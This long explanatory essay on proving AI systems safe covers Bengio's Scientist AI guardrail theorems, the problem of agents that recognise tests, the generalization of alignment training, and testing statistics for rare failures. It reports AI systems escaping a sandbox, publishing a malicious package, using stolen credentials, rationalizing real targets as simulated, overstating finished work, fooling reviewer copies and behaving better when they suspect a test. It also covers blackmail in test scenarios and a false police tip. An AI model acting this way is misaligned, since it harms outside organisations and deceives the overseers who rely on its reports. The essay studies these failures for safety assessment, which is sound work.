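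An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one, representing a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with *d* directions, of which *m* matter for the harm. If the arrow points in a random direction, the harmful directions contain on average *m*/*d* of its squared length. For example, if *d* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the average share is 1%. If a Predictor is dangerous when its share reaches 5%, the appendix's formula then puts the fraction of dangerous Predictors below 10⁻⁸⁹. With *m* = 400, the average share is 4%, and the formula guarantees only that the fraction is below about one in 420.

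Real errors don't point in random directions. The appendix warns that its exponent can collapse if errors gather in the harmful directions because the training objective barely penalises them there. The design requires a minimum share of safety questions in training to try to prevent this.

### Whether training could favour dangerous Predictors

*C*_bad has to stay small throughout training, as a random network becomes a very capable one. The paper argues that nothing in consequence-invariant training rewards a Predictor for bringing about *H*. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, if danger correlated with something the training algorithm responds to, such as gradient size. The paper suggests checking whether such features help identify Predictors that fail on a stand-in for the real danger.

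In an interview recorded in April 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio said the mathematics protects against anything that a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck. "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" he asked. The theorem is less reassuring than this suggests, because its bands group Predictors by accuracy. It therefore compares a well-trained Predictor with random networks that are just as accurate, and an accurate network might do plenty of harm. Random networks that accurate are also so rare that nobody could sample enough of them to measure how many are dangerous.

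Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly. Researchers could search a loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

For readers who doubt the argument about *C*_bad, the paper offers a simpler result. As computing power grows without limit, *Q* approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that used the posterior. The result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough, or what happens with less.

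### What the bound leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the true probability. If the drug company's data contain no sign that a compound damages the heart, the posterior will underestimate the hazard, and a Predictor that recommends the compound can count as safe. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes of this kind or misuse by people. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and it applies to only one Predictor at a time.

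Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.001, and the effects of 10,000 answers add. The total increase could reach 10, which would multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. Limiting the risk of each answer therefore doesn't ensure that the whole deployment stays within *A*_safe. The paper treats staying within *A*_safe as a further condition, which developers have to check or assume for each deployment.

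Agents built on the Predictor are the largest omission, because customers want agents. A developer could build such an agent with the kind of query loop described earlier. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately from the guardrail might learn to find questions the guardrail gets wrong. He would train one network to do both jobs and steer the agent away from cases where the guardrail is unsure. He says the same kind of mathematics gives this agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 paper leaves agents to future work.

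### Bounding the harm from a single action

The safety theorem is about whether the Predictor matches the posterior. An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), deals with the possibility that the posterior itself is misleading about a particular action. It describes a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the majority can outweigh the member who is right. If it always adopts the highest estimate, it is safe, but one member with a baseless theory can block every action. The paper proposes a compromise that takes account of how well the data support each theory.

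Suppose the company has three theories about a new compound.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.0050 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by posterior probability, is 0.77%. The cautious rule picks the theory with the largest product, which is C, and uses its estimate of 50%. The paper proves that with enough data the rule's estimate will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough. The proof requires that the observations are independent draws from the same process and that the true theory had a nonzero prior probability.

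A second result drops the independence assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true chance of harm at every moment, as long as α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. In the table, setting α at 5% keeps A and B and gives a bound of 2%. Setting it at 0.5% also keeps C and raises the bound to 50%. If the true theory had a prior of one in 1,000 and the company wanted 99% confidence, α would have to be below one in 100,000, and a high harm estimate from a very unlikely theory could then be enough to block an action.

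Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulation of a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. Only 1,024 theories were possible, so the posterior was easy to compute. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee would have required α below about 0.00005, well towards the overcautious end of the range.

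The guardrail in the 2026 design uses the plain average, so the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it. Combining the design with that bound would require an efficient search for cautious theories and a correction for the network's errors. The 2024 paper lists both as open problems.

### Objections

One difficulty is that a forecast can make itself true. Suppose publishing a 90% chance of a bank run would frighten customers into causing one, while publishing 5% would keep them calm. Either forecast would then be accurate if published. The 2025 proposal was to make forecasts for an imagined world in which the AI has no influence. This removes the problem but makes the forecasts less useful to people who intend to act on them. In the 2026 version, the Predictor forecasts the effects of publishing each number, and the Scaffold chooses which one to publish under written and audited rules. *Unbiased Canonical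 Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the choice between self-consistent forecasts from the Predictor to the Scaffold. Somebody still has to write the rule for making that choice, and in this example the rule would in effect decide whether there is a bank run.

Another objection is that the network might know things it doesn't report, or contain a goal-seeking process that nobody trained for. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design will run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. The 2026 paper responds to this kind of worry by arguing that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and that training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. It concedes that the network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words. A hidden process could also give coherent explanations while distorting the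 answers that matter for safety. The paper relies on the claim that such coordinated distortions are rare, so the objection again depends on the size of *R*_shell and *C*_bad.

Critics also doubt that the Scientist AI will arrive in time. According to Wiblin, who conducted the interview, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while matching the leading companies' models would cost billions. Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, since only the objective and the data format change. Running an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor alongside an existing agent would roughly double the computing cost.

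### How much of it exists

Several parts of the design are still requirements that no algorithm meets. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete procedure for achieving it. It also requires a training objective that only the posterior minimises, and leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. Consequence-invariance in the mathematical sense is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and its exact relation to the plain rule against rewarding consequences is an open question.

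The paper also says that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, which rules out the cheapest way to build one. LawZero still plans to begin with cheaper versions. Bengio described the first as a scrappy system "where probably the math doesn't apply", though he thinks it would make a useful guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal argument, calls the argument "not an absolute guarantee" and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The slot-machine simulation tested the 2024 guardrails and did not test whether a large Predictor would develop goals.

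### What probability the theorem could support

The theorem bounds harmful agency that gets past the guardrail, which depends on both *p* and *q*. A Predictor with hidden goals counts as dangerous only if deploying it with the guardrail would raise the risk of *H* by more than *A*_safe. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the chance that the system is an agent, which the drug company in an earlier example needed to be at most one in 50,000.

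That may be closer to what the company needs to know, but it makes the choice of *A*_safe important. Suppose *H* has a 1% chance of happening even if the system never answers. With *A*_safe at 1, a Predictor that raised the chance to 2.7% would still count as safe. To keep the added risk below one in a million, the company would have to set *A*_safe at about 0.0001. A stricter limit classes more Predictors as dangerous, which may raise *R*_shell.

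Even then, nobody has estimated *R*_shell or *C*_bad for any real network, so the theorem can't yet justify a probability for one, whether one in 50,000 or one in ten. If researchers showed that the product was 10⁻²⁰ under the paper's assumptions, the company's remaining doubt would be almost entirely about whether those assumptions held for its own training run.

A Scientist AI could lower the risk sooner as a guardrail on other companies' agents. If it stopped nine out of ten catastrophes that a misaligned agent would otherwise cause, *q* would fall tenfold. Developers could test a claim of that size by experiment. The experiments would have to include agents that try to get past the guardrail, since Bengio expects a separately trained agent to look for the guardrail's mistakes.

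## Evidence that an agent is aligned

Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI, and many of the systems that companies now sell are agents. A developer that releases an agent has to show that it is aligned. Nate Soares, whose 50% threshold came up earlier, describes three possible grounds for trusting such a system:

- People can check its outputs so thoroughly that its goals no longer matter.
- People understand its thinking well enough to know that it never considered doing harm.
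- It has a long record on similar tasks, and its developers have already corrected the faults that appeared.

Soares thinks all three fail for the launch he has in mind, the first use of a system powerful enough to transform the world. He assumes that such a system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and admits he has trouble imagining a slower transition. Researchers who expect gradual progress think no single model will be that far ahead. If so, developers can make many mistakes and learn from them, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. They can also use each model to help check its only slightly more capable successor.

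The evidence would still matter if progress were gradual. A misaligned model that helps design its successor could give the successor its own goals and leave any takeover to a later, more capable model. Developers learn only from the mistakes they notice, so even the optimists' case depends on at least one of the three grounds holding for each new model.

### Checking the outputs

Whether an AI system is a tool or an agent, people can test a molecule it proposes more easily than a large plan. Soares says that a real plan is more like a tree than a story: build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, then decide what to build next. Most of the later steps don't exist when people approve the plan, so they are trusting how the system will think when it decides those steps. They therefore need to understand its thinking.

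The gradualists answer that people can check a new model's work with the help of an older model they already trust. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes trying something close to this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects, often with no person involved along the way. The models tended to skip the harder parts of a task and then report that they had finished, with a long list of what they had done. Opus 4.5 did this when he asked it to reproduce and extend a published experiment. If he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't.

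Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. Their reviews were reasonably accurate in simple cases. In harder ones, the write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that failed work had succeeded, occasionally even after he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' judgements were a poor guide to real progress.

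These are Greenblatt's impressions alone, and he says his way of using the models probably makes such problems more common. They are still evidence against the hope that models can check each other, because the reviewers failed mostly on work that people would also find hard to check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expects developers to eventually hand over this kind of work to AIs, including the alignment of later systems and decisions about strategy. Output checks are therefore weakest on the tasks where a misaligned agent could do the most damage.

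### Understanding the thinking

Soares doubts that anyone can understand a modern system's thinking, because developers train these systems rather than build them and have little grasp of what happens inside. He also expects harmful strategies to arise by default, since power helps with almost any goal. He considers this the weakest of his three objections. Gradualists reply that a developer doesn't need complete understanding. They say a deceptive model would have to get past people and models that read its written reasoning, and past probes of its internal activity. They doubt that training pushes models toward deception hard enough to beat all these checks.

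Researchers had a chance to try the methods after a serious failure. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and published a fuller assessment in September. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

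In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and waited for the target to install it. It needed an email address to register an account, and for a while it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One of the machines leaked credentials that the model used to enter a firm's live database.

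In its written reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic initially accepted this as the model's belief and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the model's own statements, and ran experiments to test them.

| What the researchers did | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so for about 1% of its actions |
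| Paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems | Up to 88% of answers admitted this soon after it chose its plan, about 15% by action 250, and almost none when it published the package |
| Described the question as a private note that operators would not read | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it left its sandbox about 45% of the time either way |
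| Stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |

When the model conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning and found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. But some of the model's answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest.

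Anyone who had read only the written reasoning would have reached the wrong conclusion, as Anthropic first did. The later experiments revealed much more, but the researchers already knew which transcript to examine and which actions had caused harm, and a reviewer checking a model before release does not know either of these things.

The researchers also examined the network's internal activity with two tools. One produces a paragraph describing the activity, which can contain made-up details. The other measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word, and it can only score single words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

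Written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour and tracing its causes. This research may well prevent accidents, but it doesn't let a developer say that a system never considered doing harm.

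### A record on similar tasks

Soares objects to relying on track records because a task big enough to transform the world has no safe practice version. A system capable of the task could probably also tell practice from the real thing, and would have reason to behave well during practice. This objection seems too strict for ordinary products. If the drug designer has proposed 999 sound molecules, the next will probably be sound too. But it is hard to decide which tasks are similar enough for the record to count as evidence.

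After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe, so the record looks very clean.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This is compatible with the finding from the 481 million transcripts, because few of those can have combined a hard hacking task with an open internet connection.

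A good result in the record can also be due to luck. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When researchers reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking.

Task length also matters. Researchers inserted a reminder into Mythos 5's transcript that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% of the time when three turns did. The incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a short test of whether a model obeys its instructions would have been a poor guide to its behavior in them.

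Developers run alignment audits before release partly to make up for gaps in the record. An audit puts the model in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic says that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution. In the one it has since built, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

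The newer models are evidently better, but it is hard to tell how good they are. They took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. They may have recognised that nobody could get hurt, but they may also share Mythos 5's habit of convincing itself that its surroundings are simulated.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes audit results hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

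Anthropic's interpretability researchers then identified a pattern in the network's activity that was associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. This is one of the best results so far for using interpretability to check a model before release, because it exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. But the method only partly suppressed recognition, so the rate without any recognition could be higher. Changing a network's activity may also alter its behaviour in other ways, and the 8% applies to artificial scenarios rather than ordinary use.

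Anthropic chose not to publish its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it.

Anthropic was more confident about Claude Opus 4.6. As Upstox reported, the model reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or a test, and generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected that it was. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it was hiding important problems, because the company had improved its tests and also had evidence from interpretability and pilot deployments. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The delay happened because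 an earlier search had missed the transcripts, not because of evaluation awareness.

Strengthening a model's belief that it is in a test doesn't always improve its behaviour. When researchers added signs that the internet was fake in the Mythos 5 experiments, the model almost never wrote that its target might be real, but it left its sandbox about as often as before. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better because it recognised a test of its ethics, whereas Mythos 5 justified attacking real systems by claiming that they were part of an exercise. A developer therefore can't correct an audit's results by assuming that recognising a test always makes a model look better than it is.

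### How far alignment training carries over

Training can cover only a small fraction of the situations an agent will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how a model behaves in the rest. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios in which it could achieve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained versions of the model on different material.

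| Extra training | Harmful choices |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with an assistant that behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with an assistant that also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

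Training on good reasons helped much more than training on good examples. The advice data was also quite different from the test, since a user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that was modelled on the test, and the model trained on it did better on a broader set of audits.

Training on scenarios like the test lowered the rate of harmful choices on the test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because the developer loses a warning sign while the underlying problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

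The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning. But the good behaviour seems to be partly tied to the character of Claude. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks.

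In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents used. Developers can use such documents to shape a model's values, but this also means that a reviewer can't predict what a model has learned by inspecting only the final stage of its training.

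Some alignment work no longer needs much human effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and checked the result against public tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits conducted through long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had tests, and a developer also has to worry about failures that nobody has thought to test for.

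Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where some methods generalized well and others barely at all. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which both came after Opus 4.5, attacked real systems.

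Milder failures occur in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the hacking incidents.

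IANS reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 once told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail test. Nothing indicates that this training caused the false tip, but a model can learn to refuse blackmail in a story and still file a false statement through a form on a web page.

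Newer tests keep finding other problems. In a follow-up to its blackmail research, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. It presents these cases as starting points for measuring similar failures, which should help with later models. The original audit of a model already on sale may not have covered these problems.

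### Two readings of present models

Many researchers think that current models are mostly well-behaved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most of them "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human, though he finds the choice close. He worries mainly about future models. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, although it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

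Greenblatt disagrees with the label "well aligned". In his experience, the models oversell their work, play down problems and often cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest. He suspects that training rewards work that looks successful, because graders can't easily tell whether a hard task has gone well. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes from a jumble of habits and motivated reasoning.

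Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree less about the facts than their labels suggest. Greenblatt does not think the models have coherent misaligned goals or sabotage work on purpose, and he has not seen Anthropic's models tell clear, obviously intentional lies. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its hacking incidents, and no attempt to evade oversight. Both describe models that pursue a task too single-mindedly and rationalize doing so. A user with a simple programming job may rarely see this, while someone who runs agents for hours on work that is hard to check will see it often.

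Greenblatt's reading fits the 2026 incidents better. An aligned agent, as defined earlier, does what people intend even in untested situations, and Mythos 5 did not. By that definition, the chance that a current agent is misaligned in some respect is close to 100%. The chance that such misalignment leads to catastrophe is far smaller, because an agent that exaggerates its progress is not trying to gain power. A company that estimates *p* therefore has to say how far an agent must depart from the intended goals to count as misaligned. If it counts only agents that would seek power over people, *p* may be low, but then it can't justify a low *q* by the mildness of everyday failures.

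Everyday misalignment could also become dangerous. Greenblatt describes how a model might try to appear successful over longer periods and by broader means, including tampering with the records that people use to judge it. A sufficiently capable model might eventually take control because that was the surest way to keep its results looking good. He sees about a 70% chance that the behaviour he observes on his kind of task will be greatly reduced within a year. But he expects similar problems to persist on work so hard to check that human experts disagree about it, which is often true of alignment research.

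### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that before an audit, a developer sees a 10% chance that its agent is misaligned in a way that could lead to catastrophe. An aligned agent would always pass the audit, but a misaligned one would also pass 80% of the time, perhaps because it recognises tests or because the audit doesn't cover the situations that matter. The agent passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is misaligned is now

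(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8.2%.

The audit has lowered the developer's estimate of the chance of misalignment by less than two percentage points. The table shows the chance that remains after a pass, for other initial estimates and better audits.

| Chance of misalignment before the audit | 80% of misaligned agents pass | 20% pass | 1% pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 1% |
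| 10% | 8.2% | 2.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

A developer would learn more from a failed audit than from a passed one. If 5% of aligned agents also failed because of some harmless quirk, a failure would raise the chance of misalignment from 10% to 31%, while a pass would lower it only to 8.6%. The audit is worth running because it sometimes detects a misaligned model, but a developer can't rely on a pass to justify release.

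Repeating the audit helps only if each attempt gives a misaligned agent a new chance of failing. Ten independent audits would bring the 8.2% down to 1.2%. But an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. If the 80% of misaligned agents that pass are those that recognise every test of this kind, the chance of misalignment stays at 8.2% however many times the audit is repeated.

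A different kind of audit can help more than repeating the same one. If suppressing the agent's recognition of tests cut the share of misaligned agents that pass from 80% to 40%, an agent that passed would have a 4.3% chance of being misaligned. That is a worthwhile gain, but still far from the one in 100,000 that the drug company needed in an earlier example. Starting from a 10% chance of misalignment, the company would need an audit that only about one in 11,000 misaligned agents could pass.

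The 80% is an assumption, and nobody knows the figure for a real audit. Researchers can estimate it by training bad goals into some models and seeing how many of these planted goals auditors find without knowing which models have them. The estimate would apply only to planted goals, and the coherence results described earlier suggest that these may be easier to catch than goals that formed during a model's main training. An audit that finds nine out of ten planted goals could therefore miss most of the goals that formed during main training.

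## What testing can prove about rare failures

A developer could count a system's failures instead of trying to determine its goals. If the system gets through a million test conversations without doing harm, its failure rate must be low, whatever goes on inside it, and the developer can calculate how low with simple arithmetic.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has a probability *f* of doing harm in each conversation, independent of the others. The chance that *n* test conversations all go well is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. A developer who sees no harm in *n* test conversations can therefore be 95% confident that *f* is at most about 3/*n*, and 99% confident that it is at most about 4.6/*n*.

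After a million clean test conversations, the failure rate could thus be as high as three per million. For a product that handles a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To show that there would be at most one a day, the developer would need three billion clean test conversations.

The rule holds only if the developer sets the test in advance. Suppose the developer tests 20 versions of a system, each with a failure rate right at the limit, and releases one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

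A test with no successful attempts at a dangerous task gives even less assurance if someone can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a dangerous task with four stages and failed all ten tries at each stage. They calculated that if every failure sends an agent back to the start, it could make 185 tries before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

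Many models that look safe still have rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. For each request, they compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 of its randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests where the most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
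| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### A hundred thousand years of testing

For machines that run continuously, engineers count hours instead of conversations. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. One way to get this result is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is then *n*/(*n* + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *n*.

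To support aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours, a manufacturer would have to test for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. That much testing would give only even odds, and by the 3/*n* rule, 95% confidence would take three times as long.

AI systems are easier to copy than aircraft, and a million copies of a model would log a billion hours in six weeks. A rich developer might be able to afford the computing but would still need realistic tests. Bloomfield and Rushby consider even a failure rate of one in 1,000 very demanding to establish by testing. The testers have to reproduce the real environment, draw cases at random from an accurate picture of how people will use the system, and judge every result correctly.

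The tests also have to be independent. A million conversations that all probe the same few weaknesses provide far less evidence than a million independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor with weak evidence about the system can lose confidence in it as tests without failures accumulate. This can happen because strongly correlated tests would also produce a long run without failures, so the run may be stronger evidence that the tests are correlated than that the system is reliable.

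### How aviation gets by with less

Aircraft makers can avoid testing for 115,000 years because they know something about the system before testing starts. They work out the hazards, write requirements that deal with them, and check that the design meets the requirements and that the software matches the design. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if this work leaves the makers 95% sure that the system has no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure make another 10*n* hours without one likely. The method used to reach this result is called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

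It is conservative because the engineers, who don't know how often a faulty system would fail, assume whichever rate makes the forecast worst. A fault that caused frequent failures would probably have shown up in the first *n* hours, and one that caused extremely rare failures would probably stay hidden for the next 10*n*. The worst rate is therefore in between, and it matters only in the 5% of cases where there is a fault. The chance of another 10*n* clean hours is then at least 96%. With no prior knowledge, the formula above gives 9%.

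If the engineering behind a system makes it 95% likely to have no faults, the system is at least 95% likely never to fail, even if nobody tests it. Testing adds little unless there is a great deal of it. To be 99.999% sure that the system will get through a period of use without failing, its engineers would need about 1,900 times as many hours of failure-free testing as hours of use.

### Gradual release

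A manufacturer can start with only a few aircraft, so in the first year it needs confidence for perhaps 100,000 hours instead of a billion. With the tenfold multiplier, that requires 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies can complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without failure, that record supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *bootstrapping*. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) likewise finds that failure-free operation can increase confidence that a system has no faults, though a single failure proves that it has one.

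Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when a company relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when the company starts with well-founded confidence in the design. Early users still face more risk than later ones, because there is less evidence that the system is safe when they use it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day and further experience only lowers the estimated risk.

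This is sensible for many AI failures. The drug company could give its system to fifty vetted chemists before releasing it to hospitals, and if the system tends to overlook side effects, somebody will probably notice while the harm is small. The reply to Koopman fails for a catastrophe, because everyone alive is exposed to the risk from the first release. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but a developer that replaces its model every few months starts a new record each time, for a system with new abilities.

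### Why the engineers' starting point is missing

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think developers can get the initial 95% for a neural network. Training shapes the network's behaviour through a large but limited set of examples, and nobody can tell how the network works by inspecting it. One standard check on aircraft software requires engineers to show that any part of the program that doesn't come from a requirement can't cause unacceptable harm. This is difficult for a language model because hardly any of its billions of learned numbers comes from a requirement.

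A mathematical proof about the network would avoid this problem, but Bloomfield and Rushby call current proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative. Levy and Perl note that exact verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Without the starting confidence, the developer needs roughly one hour of failure-free testing for each hour of use to have even odds that the system will run without failure.

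### Searching for failures

Developers can try to improve on random sampling by deliberately searching for failures. Red teams, which are people or programs that try to make a model misbehave, do this before most major releases. If they find a failure, the developer knows the model can fail in that way, but it is hard to tell what finding none means. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that red teams can miss failures by looking in the wrong places, and can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

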